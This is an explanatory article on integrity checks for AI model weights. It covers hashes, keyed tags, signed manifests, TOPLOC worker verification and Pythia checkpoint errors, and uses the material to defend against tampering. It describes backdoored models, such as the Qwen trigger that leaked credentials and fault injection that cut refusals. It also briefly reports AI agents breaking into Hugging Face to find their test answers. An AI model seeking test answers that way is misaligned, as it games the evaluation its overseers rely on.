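# Verification tokens for model weights and the rejection of altered weights before inference

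## What a verification token is and when altered weights are rejected

A trained AI model is stored mostly as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and during inference, when someone runs the model, the computer combines them with the input to produce an answer. Anyone who can change the weights can change the answers, so before running a model, operators want to know that it still has the weights its maker produced. They usually compute a short value while the weights are good, keep it, and compute it again later. If the two values differ, the software refuses to run the model. Here, a "verification token" is any short value computed from a model's stored state and checked later to detect a change.

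"Verification token" is a description, not a standard term. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "data integrity code", and engineers mostly say checksum, digest, tag or signature. "Token" also has other meanings in the same field. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and Cohere's *verifying deployment* uses the word for a pass that expires after a few minutes. A service issues that pass after examining an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of the software and settings a machine started with.

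### Weights and the rest of the model state

Reading the weights does not reveal tampering because, as Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) point out in *TamperNN*, weights show no explicit behaviour on inspection, unlike source code. When they shifted the first-layer weights of a toy classifier by 0.1, the border between the two classes moved enough to misclassify some points. Their more worrying example is a face-recognition model that other researchers had retrained to contain a trojan, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the image. The altered model lost only 2.35% accuracy on average on the original test data, so someone trying it on ordinary faces would have had little reason for suspicion.

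Testing can catch some changes. If a change alters the model's answer to a fraction p of all queries, s independent queries reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a change affecting 1% of answers takes 458 queries to detect with 99% confidence. A trojan that reacts to one secret pattern has a p close to zero on ordinary queries, so detecting it this way would take an impractical number of them. Comparing hashes avoids this problem because even a harmless-looking change to the weights alters the hash. But it requires direct access to the weights, which customers of a remote service normally lack.

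Weights are also not the only thing worth checking. Model state means everything stored that affects the output. Besides the weights, it includes:

- scale factors, which turn weights stored as small integers back into the numbers they stand for;
- the computation graph, the list of operations the model performs and their order;
- the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers and back;
- the configuration, including any template that the software wraps around each prompt;
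- caches, the intermediate results that a model keeps while it runs.

An attacker can use any of these. According to NVIDIA, someone who can write to the tokenizer's file can make a model read "deny" as "allow". *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in the computation graph, which checksums of the weights alone miss. Attackers have already used the prompt template against real users. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file and later altered the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program, neither of which requires changing the weights.

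### Hash, keyed tag and signature

Three kinds of value serve as verification tokens. Write W for the exact bytes that the token covers.

| | Formula | Who can compute it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash (digest) | t = H(W) | Anyone | Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of t |
| Keyed tag (MAC) | t = MAC_k(W) | Holders of the secret key k | Holders of the same key k |
| Signature | s = Sign_sk(H(W)) | The holder of the private key sk | Anyone who has the matching public key pk |

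The function H is public and uses no secret. It takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Since there are more possible files than digests, some files must share a digest, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. Finding one by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. *Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes on hash functions, estimates that this would take all the computers that mine Bitcoin roughly eight million years. The choice of function matters, because researchers broke the older SHA-1 and produced two different PDF files with the same digest.

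MAC stands for message authentication code. To check a keyed tag, the verifier recomputes it with the key k and compares the two, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. NIST points out that if only two parties hold the key, the receiver knows the other one made the tag, but if three or more hold it, the receiver can still tell that the data are intact but not who produced them.

A signature removes that ambiguity by using two keys, a secret key sk for signing and a public key pk for verifying. The signer hashes W and signs the digest with sk to produce s. The verifier hashes the received bytes and runs a verification procedure on that digest, s and pk, which outputs "valid" or "invalid". Because only the digest is signed, the slow public-key arithmetic is limited to a few dozen bytes however large the model is.

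A token's length affects the chance of a false acceptance, in which an altered state passes the check. If a token is b bits long and behaves like a random number, a blind alteration passes with probability 2^−b, which is negligible at 256 bits, about one in four billion at 32 bits, and one in 256 at 8 bits. Designers who want to check weights very often, using little time and memory, have a reason to accept shorter tokens despite the higher chance of false acceptance.

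### One changed bit in five weights

Suppose a model has five 8-bit weights: 72, 101, 108, 108 and 111. With a scale factor of 0.01, they represent 0.72, 1.01, 1.08, 1.08 and 1.11. The model multiplies each weight by the matching input, adds the products, and refuses a request if the sum is below zero. For the inputs 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, the sum is 0.72 − 1.01 = −0.29, so the model refuses.

In binary, 72 is 01001000. An attacker changes the third digit from 0 to 1, which gives 01101000, or 104. The first weight now stands for 1.04, the sum is 1.04 − 1.01 = 0.03, and the model complies. For every request whose first input is zero, the altered model gives the same answer as the original.

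The SHA-256 digest of the original five bytes begins with 185f8db3, and that of the altered bytes begins with 2cf24dba. In ASCII, the two sets of bytes spell "Hello" and "hello", and CodeKit's *Understanding SHA-256 Hash* lists both digests in full. An operator who stored the first digest and now computes the second knows that something has changed, though not what, and can refuse to run the model.

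If the attacker can also write to the place where the operator keeps the digest, they can hash the altered weights, which anyone can do, and overwrite 185f8db3… with 2cf24dba…. The next check then compares the altered weights with their own digest and succeeds. For this reason, NIST recommends against using a hash on its own unless there is very little risk that an adversary will recompute it.

In February 2016, intruders broke into the website of the Linux Mint operating system and pointed its download links at a copy with a backdoor. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reported that they also changed the checksum shown on the site so that the bad copy would verify. The site used MD5, a broken hash function, but *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* explains that SHA-256 would have failed in the same way, because whoever can change the link can change the checksum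 beside it. The project did sign its releases, but its download page didn't mention the signatures or how to check them.

A keyed tag stops the substitution because the attacker needs MAC_k of the altered weights and, without k, can only guess it. A signature also stops it, because the old signature is valid only for the digest 185f8db3… and making a new one requires sk. NIST notes that a public key does not need to be secret but does need protection against alteration. An attacker who can replace the verifier's copy of pk with a different public key can sign the altered weights with the matching private key, and the check succeeds again. Likewise, a plain hash is adequate if its owner keeps the reference value somewhere the attacker cannot write, such as the owner's own laptop when the file is on someone else's server. With a key, the owner can store the token anywhere, including next to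 the weights.

Keys do not help against old or misplaced data. An attacker can put back last year's weights together with last year's tag, which is still valid. If each block of a large file has its own tag, an attacker can also swap two blocks along with their tags. Both attacks fail if each tag also covers the version number v and the block's position i, as in t_i = MAC_k(v, i, W_i), and the verifier knows which version to expect. A signed manifest, which lists a model's files with the hash of each, lets one signature cover a whole model.

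In practice, a verification token is usually a hash combined with a key, an identity, a position or a version. Knowing the hash function is little help in judging how well a scheme protects a model. It is more useful to know which parts of the model state the token covers, when the check takes place, who could forge the token, and what the software does after a mismatch.

### From download to computation

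Model weights arrive over a network, are stored on a disk, and are then loaded into memory. The processor reads them from memory each time the model computes something.

**download → disk → memory → computation**

A check covers only the bytes as they were when it ran. It misses any change made between checking the data and using them, an interval called the time-of-check gap. If an operator verifies a model only on the day of the download, the gap includes all the time the file then spends on disk before it is first run. The industry group CoSAI, in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), therefore advises users to verify right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model from disk into memory. Even then, a program that reads the file once to hash it and again to load it leaves a gap between the two reads. It is safer to read the file once, hash the copy in memory and use that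 copy.

Attackers can exploit a gap of well under a second between checking a file and loading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws that the security firm Zafran found in diffusers, a popular library for loading models. The library fetched a model in two requests but applied its trust check only to what it received in the first. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could get malicious code past the check. Zafran measured this window at around 0.3 seconds. The flaw concerned code in the repository, not weights, but a check on weights can leave the same kind of gap. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026 by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

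Closing the gap before loading does not protect the weights during or after loading. A server typically loads the weights once and then reads them from memory repeatedly for as long as it runs. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check at load time does not guarantee integrity during inference. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the loading step itself can be attacked. A single electromagnetic pulse, applied while a small device was loading a language model, corrupted a chosen layer in memory and cut the model's refusals by about half or more. The file on disk stayed intact, and the damage lasted until the next reload.

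A scheme is fail-fast if it stops at the first failed check, before the altered state can influence an output. A server that starts answering at once and hashes its weights in the background may report tampering accurately, but minutes after it has sent out altered answers. Separate hashes for each file or block let the software stop at the first bad one, whereas a single hash over a huge file gives no result until the software has read the whole file. Refusing to run makes a corrupted model unavailable, so an attacker who can flip one bit, or a faulty memory chip, can take the service down. Some operators will want the software to fetch a clean copy or repair the damage, and for a model that steers a moving machine, a sudden stop may itself be dangerous.

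### Unchanged, authentic and well-behaved

A model state is unchanged if its bytes equal those from which someone computed the token, and authentic if a particular, named party stands behind those bytes. A successful check does not show that the model behaves well, because no computation on the bytes of a file can establish that.

Model files can match their published hashes without coming from the publisher they claim. In spring 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face with a description copied from OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal data from text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its loading script installed data-stealing malware on Windows machines. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that figure. If it had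 listed hashes of its own files, the files would have matched them. A signature would have helped only users who required a key already known to belong to OpenAI, since the impostor could have signed the files with its own key.

CoSAI similarly separates claims about a model. One signed statement can give the model's digest, another the process that produced it, and another a property, such as its score on a benchmark. Each signature establishes who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. NIST likewise notes that a keyed tag detects changes made after someone generated it, not errors that were already there. If a producer signs weights that contain a trojan, every later check will succeed, a limit that *BadEngram* (2026) also acknowledges for its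 own pre-load verifier.

A changed digest also doesn't show that a model has become worse. A copy that someone has compressed, or retrained to remove a fault, has different bytes from the original but may behave just as well or better. A security fix and an act of sabotage both change the digest, so no one can tell them apart from the digest alone.

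## Comparing a plain hash before use in INTELLECT-2 and the Pythia checkpoints

The simplest scheme computes a plain hash of the downloaded file, without a key, and compares it with a published hash before loading the file. The company Prime Intellect used this check in 2025 while training INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, partly on other people's computers.

INTELLECT-2 was trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, software scored the attempts, and training adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Outside contributors' machines, called workers, generated the attempts, and a trusted cluster did the training. Anyone could join, and four consumer graphics cards were enough, according to the launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*. Each training step changed the weights, so the workers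 repeatedly needed new copies.

### From the trainers to a worker

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how a checkpoint reached a worker:

1. The training machines save the new weights, about 62 GB, and compute their SHA-256 digest. This is the reference value.
2. An origin server cuts the file into pieces called shards. The default size in the software's documentation, Prime Intellect's *Shardcast*, is 50 MB, which would make about 1,240 shards.
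3. Relay servers fetch the shards and pass them on. To save time, they start before they have the whole checkpoint.
4. The worker downloads the shards, choosing relays at random but favouring fast and reliable ones, and joins them into one file.
5. The worker hashes the joined file and compares the result with the reference value, which it also gets from the relays.
6. If the two match, the worker loads the weights and starts generating attempts. If they differ, it discards the file and tries the next checkpoint.

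Hashing the joined file catches shards that are damaged, missing or in the wrong order. But a single hash can be checked only after all 62 GB have arrived, and a mismatch doesn't show which shard was at fault.

The worker doesn't download the same checkpoint again. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, so a second attempt would finish about 28 minutes after the first began. In one of the two main experiments, the trainers needed only about 22 minutes for a full step, so newer weights would already be on their way. The project usually rejected work done with outdated weights, and the relays kept only the last five checkpoints. Refusing to run therefore left a worker idle for a while, but the rest of the project carried on. A company that serves customers from a single model would have no next checkpoint to wait for.

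Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting workers pass shards to each other, although this would have reduced the load on the relays. They were mainly concerned about the added complexity and that workers would see each other's network addresses and could attack one another. Each shard would also have needed its own check, so that a worker could accept one from a stranger. With central relays, the team could limit how many requests each address made and block machines that misbehaved.

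### Who supplies the reference value

A worker has to trust the trainers to compute the reference value, which adds little because they also produce the weights. But the worker has to trust the relays too. In Shardcast, a text file called distribution.txt lists each version with its SHA-256 digest, and the servers that deliver the shards also deliver this file. Someone who took over a relay could therefore replace both the shards and the file, as the Linux Mint intruders did with a download and its checksum. Jaghouar and colleagues call the relays trusted, and the design depends on that. If the trainers signed each digest, workers that already had the right public key would no longer depend on the relays for this check.

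The check mostly protected workers from accidentally using a damaged checkpoint. A worker that did so risked a penalty for submitting bad work, so it had its own reason to hash the file honestly.

### Why the project also needed TOPLOC

A worker's hash check doesn't prove to anyone else that the worker ran the correct weights. The correct digest is public, so a worker can report it without downloading the weights, or can hash the right file and then run a smaller model. Workers had a motive to cheat because the project rewarded accepted work. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked the workers' computations with a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TOPLOC*.

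TOPLOC compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. An ordinary hash doesn't work for activations because two machines running the same model correctly often get slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and a difference in the last digit changes the whole SHA-256 digest. An ordinary hash does work for stored weights, because a correct copy of a file is identical to the original.

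Ong and colleagues found that rounding disturbs large activations less than small ones. For every 32 tokens of generated text, the worker therefore takes only the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden state, the numbers from which it predicts the next token. To save space, the worker submits the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each made up of a value and its position. The coefficients take up 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full set of values in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested.

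A validator, which the project trusts, then runs the worker's finished text through its own copy of the correct weights. Since the text already exists, it can process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one. It picks out its own 128 largest values and compares them with the worker's. Each value consists of an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit arithmetic, the validator rejects the work if any of these is true:

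- more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ;
- where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average;
- the median of those differences is more than 8.

Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts. TOPLOC accepted the work whenever the worker and validator ran the same model and rejected it whenever they ran different ones. It also detected all three hidden instructions the researchers added to prompts, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. When the researchers changed the hardware and software but not the model, at least 100 of the 128 exponents always matched, so honest work passed by a wide margin.

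Because of this tolerance, TOPLOC can't replace the hash. It would miss a change to the weights that moves the activations no more than rounding does, which SHA-256 would catch. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. The original tests support this less strongly. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and thought that telling them apart reliably might require identical hardware and software.

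A worker could also cheat by letting a small model write the text and then running the correct model over it, which would produce genuine activations. To catch this, INTELLECT-2 added a separate check of the probabilities that the correct model gives to the chosen tokens. If another model wrote the text, many of those probabilities are close to zero.

In INTELLECT-2, producing the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%, and validators usually finished within a minute because they checked only a random sample. The project removed workers whose files failed. If a relay had sent out altered weights with a matching digest, honest workers could have passed their own hash check, failed TOPLOC and been blamed. TOPLOC would have kept the bad work out of training, but it doesn't show who altered the weights, and it depends on a validator that the project trusts. Modelwrap addresses the separate problem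 of convincing a remote user who has no such validator.

### Identical weights under different labels

A hash can be useful even without a reference value. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each size of its Pythia language models, saved at different points in training up to step 143,000. Researchers use them to study how a model changes as it learns. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used eight checkpoints from each of six sizes to compare how early in training a researcher can read a piece of information from a model's activations with how early they can use the same information to steer its answers.

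Before using any checkpoint, Xun's software hashed the weights and required all the hashes in a series to differ:

h_i ≠ h_j for every two training steps i ≠ j

Comparing every pair of eight checkpoints takes 28 comparisons per model. Here a match indicates a fault, because training keeps adjusting the weights and checkpoints a thousand or more steps apart should never be identical. In Pythia-2.8B, the series with 2.8 billion weights, files labelled as different steps held exactly the same weights. Xun set them aside before collecting any results from them and switched to a version without this fault.

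The file sizes did not reveal this. A model's size on disk depends on the number of weights and the bytes used for each, and training changes neither. The 2.8B file is 5.68 GB, about two bytes per weight, whichever step it comes from. Loading the files would not have revealed the problem either, because the software only needs weights with the expected names and dimensions, and a copy of a real checkpoint has those. The model would also have run normally. A researcher would have measured one model eight times and might have concluded that nothing changes during training.

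Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, independently found the fault while examining five generations of Pythia-2.8B uploads. EleutherAI had trained each Pythia size in two versions, one on the Pile dataset and one on a copy of it with duplicate documents removed. In the latest upload of the standard version, the weights stored as a single file were the same at every step. The upload also included weights split over several files, which had a different fault. At each step, they were a copy of the deduplicated model's weights at that step. These copies differed from one step to the next, so they would have passed Xun's rule. Detecting this second fault requires comparing the standard and deduplicated series.

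The rule also misses copies that are nearly identical. Li found that the repeated weights in an earlier upload had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the final checkpoint of the deduplicated model (1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction). The two versions in an older, healthy upload had a similarity of only about 0.45. A hash comparison would have shown only that the files differed. Anyone could also get around the rule by changing one bit in each copy.

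Large training runs often keep several copies of the model on different machines, and these copies should stay identical throughout training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hashing the copies regularly to check that they match. In one run, the team used these checks to find a single machine that was making arithmetic errors without reporting them. The checks also exposed software bugs that would otherwise have shown up as a slow drift in training. They can't detect errors that change every copy in the same way.

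### Wrong weights with a matching hash

In the Pythia-1B series, the checkpoint for step 116,000 comes from a different training run. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, traced the error by comparing the weights. The checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 closely resembled each other but not the one between them. That checkpoint's weights are unique, so a check for duplicate hashes would not flag it. A published hash wouldn't have helped either, because the file was wrong from the first upload and the hash would have been computed from it.

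The same applies to Pythia-14M, a smaller model. Until 27 February 2026, according to EleutherAI's model description, *Pythia-14M*, the address for the standard version held a model that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated data. Every faithful download would have matched the publisher's hash, even though it was the wrong model. After EleutherAI replaced it with the right one, anyone who had kept the old hash would have found that the corrected model didn't match it.

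Li suspects a similar mix-up in the deduplicated Pythia-2.8B, whose files are undamaged. Li resumed training from its first checkpoint on both the standard and the deduplicated data, and the standard data consistently gave weights closer to the published ones. The differences were tiny, and Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Hashing the files can't settle the question, because a digest doesn't record which data produced the weights.

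These were publishing mistakes. A plain hash is better at detecting damage that happens after publication. It reliably detects an incomplete download or a few bytes corrupted on disk, and nobody has to manage a key. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 digest next to each large file, as on its *pythia-2.8b / model.safetensors* page, and a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy. But the site supplies both the file and the digest, so users depend on it as INTELLECT-2's workers depended on the relays.

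Users can reduce that dependence by keeping their own record. *ASCENT* (2026), a study of language models that handle long inputs, fixes the exact version of each model it uses and, for most of them, stores the size and SHA-256 digest of every weight file. Before each run, the software hashes the files again and stops if one has changed. For a few models, including Pythia-2.8B, the settings contain no digests, so the software can't compare the files' hashes with known values before a run. It still saves the hashes of the loaded files with the results, which helps if a file later turns out to be bad.

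Someone who later replaces the file on Hugging Face cannot change the digest the researchers stored. But if an attacker altered the weights before the researchers recorded the digest, those weights would pass every later check.

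## Signing a list of file hashes with the OpenSSF model-signing format

Users downloading a model for the first time have no digest of their own to compare it with. They need a value from the model's publisher that the website hosting the model can't replace. Publishers can provide one by listing the hash of every file in the model and signing the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature that covers a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.

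Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as a single package prevents this, but the publisher would have to sign and distribute the entire package again after changing one line of the configuration, and anyone who needed only one file would have to check all of them.

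### From a folder of files to a signature

Take a model made up of three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds the weights. The publisher's software signs them in four steps:

1. It hashes each file with SHA-256 or a similar function, which gives h₁, h₂ and h₃. It can also hash a large file in parts, so that several processors share the work.
2. It builds the manifest from the files' paths and hashes: M = {(config.json, h₁), (tokenizer.json, h₂), (model.safetensors, h₃)}. A fixed layout ensures that the same files always produce the same manifest.
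3. It signs the manifest: s = Sign_sk(H(M)).
4. It saves M, s and whatever a verifier needs to check s, such as a certificate, in a small separate file. The publisher puts this file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign models as early as possible. An insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered weights. The coalition therefore suggests signing both when training ends and at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signatures can't reveal a change made earlier inside the company.

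### Checking the signer and the files

Because an impostor can sign files too, CoSAI tells users to decide first whether they trust the signer and only then to check the files. The whole check has four steps:

1. The user states whose signature they expect, and the software confirms that the signature comes from that signer.
2. The software checks that s is valid for the manifest M.
3. It hashes the files on the user's disk and builds a second manifest, M′.
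4. It compares the two and accepts the model only if M′ = M.

If someone has changed a file, its hash in M′ differs from the one in M. A missing file appears only in M, and an added file only in M′. Red Hat signed and verified a version of IBM's Granite language model with about two billion weights, then deleted config.json and ran the check again. The check failed, although the weights were intact.

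Added files matter because the software that loads a model may load them too. Repositories often hold the same weights in several formats. One of them, pickle, can run arbitrary code when loaded. An attacker who can't alter the signed weights could add a pickle file and hope that the user's software loads it instead. Some users relax the check for added files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies the same format to instruction files for AI agents, describes an option to allow unsigned extra files, but it recommends the strict setting for production. CoSAI also lets users verify only the files they need, which is safe as long as their software loads nothing else.

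### Short-lived certificates and long-lived keys

The format doesn't require the signing key to come from a particular source. Google, which helped build the signing library, recommends a free service called Sigstore, because the average developer doesn't want to look after keys and replace them when they leak.

To sign with Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account and expires after about ten minutes. The computer signs the manifest and deletes the private key. Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, a public log that anyone can add entries to but nobody is supposed to be able to remove them from.

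Users usually check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need a log entry or a signed timestamp as evidence that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. They also specify the signer's account and the login service that authenticated it, since a different service could falsely confirm that someone else owns the same email address.

The log also helps a publisher discover forgeries, because if someone signs a model in the publisher's name, an entry appears that the publisher can't account for. Someone has to check the log to notice it, and securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a copy of the signing library, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

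A recently discovered flaw shows how much depends on the ten-minute limit. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, explains how an attacker with one stolen login token could have gone on signing as the victim indefinitely. The flaw involved a common signature method called Ed25519, in which the verifier tests an equation between points on a curve:

S·B = R + h·A

Here B is a fixed point, A is the public key, R and S are the two halves of the signature, and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key A equal to the curve's equivalent of zero. The term h·A is then zero, so the message no longer affects the check and one fixed signature is valid for every message. Since the signature never changes, a timestamp obtained for it in the first ten minutes is also valid for anything the attacker signs years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22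 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day.

Publishers can also manage their own keys. The format accepts a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, and the private key can stay inside a hardware device. The publisher then doesn't depend on Sigstore, but it has to protect a private key that may remain useful to a thief for years.

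### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA signs with its own certificate, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under a named IBM email address, but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it too.

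Hugging Face has instead relied on contributors to sign their individual changes to a repository. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined this method, Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't check the signatures. The researchers went by whether the site's interface marked a signature as verified. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported in December 2026 that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but that doesn't settle whether NVIDIA will extend its signing to the site.

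There seems to be no public count of unsigned models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than two million models and that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it has changed. NVIDIA's catalogue and IBM's Granite family can account for only a small part of what people download.

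Even when a publisher signs, the user normally has to start the check. The signing library can sign with default settings but has no default for verifying, because it can't know whom the user trusts. IBM gives its users a command to run by hand. NVIDIA's packaged serving software, NIM, automatically compares the checksums of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats the signature as a separate, manual task. The user has to:

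- find out which version of the model the software uses;
- download that version, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate;
- run the verification command.

Users who follow these instructions check a copy in a separate folder. NIM also downloads its own files, so the signature check doesn't directly cover the copy NIM uses to answer requests unless the operator makes it use the verified folder. Google has said it plans to build the library into model sites and machine-learning software, which would spare users this work.

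### Levels of assurance, and provenance before behaviour

CoSAI distinguishes three levels of maturity in model signing. The first is a signature that ties the exact files to their signer. The second adds lineage, so that users can trace a model back to the one it was built from. A company that continues training an existing model signs the result together with a link to the original's signature. The third adds software that enforces rules about the producer's signed claims, such as refusing any model trained on data the organisation doesn't trust.

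The signatures described so far belong to the first level. The format has room for more information, and securesign mentions a signed description of the model as a future addition. Reaching a higher level also depends on other companies, because a company that adapts an unsigned model can sign its own work but can't extend the chain further back.

Many companies will have to start with unsigned models. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run models with published weights. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They should use a signature to confirm that they have the file the publisher released before they test what the model does. If a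 model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

According to the guidance, testing can show how a file behaves but can't establish its identity. An experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery supports this argument. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they ran the altered model in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's login credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. If Alibaba had signed a clean original, checking the altered copy against that signature would have exposed the change immediately.

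Without a signature, a company can look for weaker evidence. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares two models' structure, tokenizers and weights to judge whether they have a common origin. But several of its measures work because they change little when someone trains a model further, so they can suggest that a file descends from Qwen but not that nobody has tampered with it since.

### A certificate from the same server as the model

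In 2026, attackers broke into several companies that store models. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that summer to look for the answers to their exercises. At Fireworks, which runs and trains models for customers, intruders viewed unfinished weights. The security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions in October. Clubic describes intruders reading data, not altering models, but an intruder with write access could make the same kind of swap as at Linux Mint.

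A signature prevents this only if the user learns from a separate source whose signature to trust. NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled those downloads could replace all three. Users can avoid this by using a certificate they obtained earlier, or by comparing the downloaded certificate with one they received through another channel.

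IBM names the expected signer on its own website, while Red Hat's demonstration downloaded the Granite model from Hugging Face. An intruder at Hugging Face could replace the weights and the signature file but could not change the signer named on IBM's site. Users lose this protection if they copy the signer's name from the download page.

### A stolen signing key

If someone steals the publisher's key and signs altered weights with it, the weights pass every step of the check. The danger is greatest when the publisher keeps the key on an internet-connected machine to sign releases automatically. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that anyone who breaks into that machine can then sign whatever they like.

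Once a publisher discovers the theft, it has to persuade all its users to stop accepting the key, and sign its genuine models again with a new one. Without a trustworthy timestamp, users can't tell a signature made before the theft from one the thief made. Sigstore limits the damage because its private keys exist only briefly. A thief would instead have to take over the publisher's account or steal its login token, and could keep requesting certificates for as long as that access lasted. But each use of that access should leave an entry in the log, which helps the publisher work out which releases to withdraw.

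An attacker can sometimes get malicious files signed without stealing a key. In December 2024, attackers compromised the software package of Ultralytics, a company known for image-recognition models. According to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), the first malicious releases came out of the project's own automated release process, with valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked password-like token, and those had no such statements. A user who required a valid statement would have rejected the later releases but installed the first ones.

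Some newer schemes check whether an approval is still in force. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which adds checks for revoked and outdated approvals to a signed manifest. These checks help only after someone has noticed a theft and revoked the approval. The public demonstration also used made-up hardware evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

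### A failed check that doesn't stop the model

NVIDIA's instructions state that the verification command returns an error code if anything doesn't match. Whether the model then runs depends on what the operator does with that code. In a typical Linux script, two commands joined by a semicolon both run, whatever happens to the first:

`verify ; serve`

With a different connector, the server starts only if verification succeeds:

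`verify && serve`

The first script may print a clear warning, but if it runs unattended, customers could receive answers from the altered model until someone reads the output. A "Signed" badge is weaker still, because it shows only that a signature exists, not that the user's copy matches it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording an unsigned model as an open risk, which also leaves the decision to the company. Accepting that risk can be sensible for an experiment on an isolated computer, but a company that wants to keep altered weights out of its products needs a rule that blocks them.

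A blocking rule also needs to cover models without a signature. If the software skips the check when the signature is missing, an attacker can bypass it by deleting the signature file.

### An old version with a valid signature

Suppose a publisher releases version 1 of a model, finds that it leaks private data, and releases a corrected version 2. An attacker who controls a download server can offer version 1, whose signature remains valid, under the name of version 2. This is called a replay, or rollback, attack. Sigstore's log doesn't prevent it, because the publisher did sign version 1. An out-of-date copy on a company's internal server can have the same effect without an attacker.

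The example in NVIDIA's instructions is a version of Llama 3.1 70B labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix". The label suggests that an earlier version had a fault, and if NVIDIA signed that version too, its signature is still valid. The standard verification command takes the expected signer as an input, but not the expected version, and the basic manifest lists only paths and hashes.

Software distributors have a solution called The Update Framework (TUF), which Nesbitt describes. It divides the signing between four roles:

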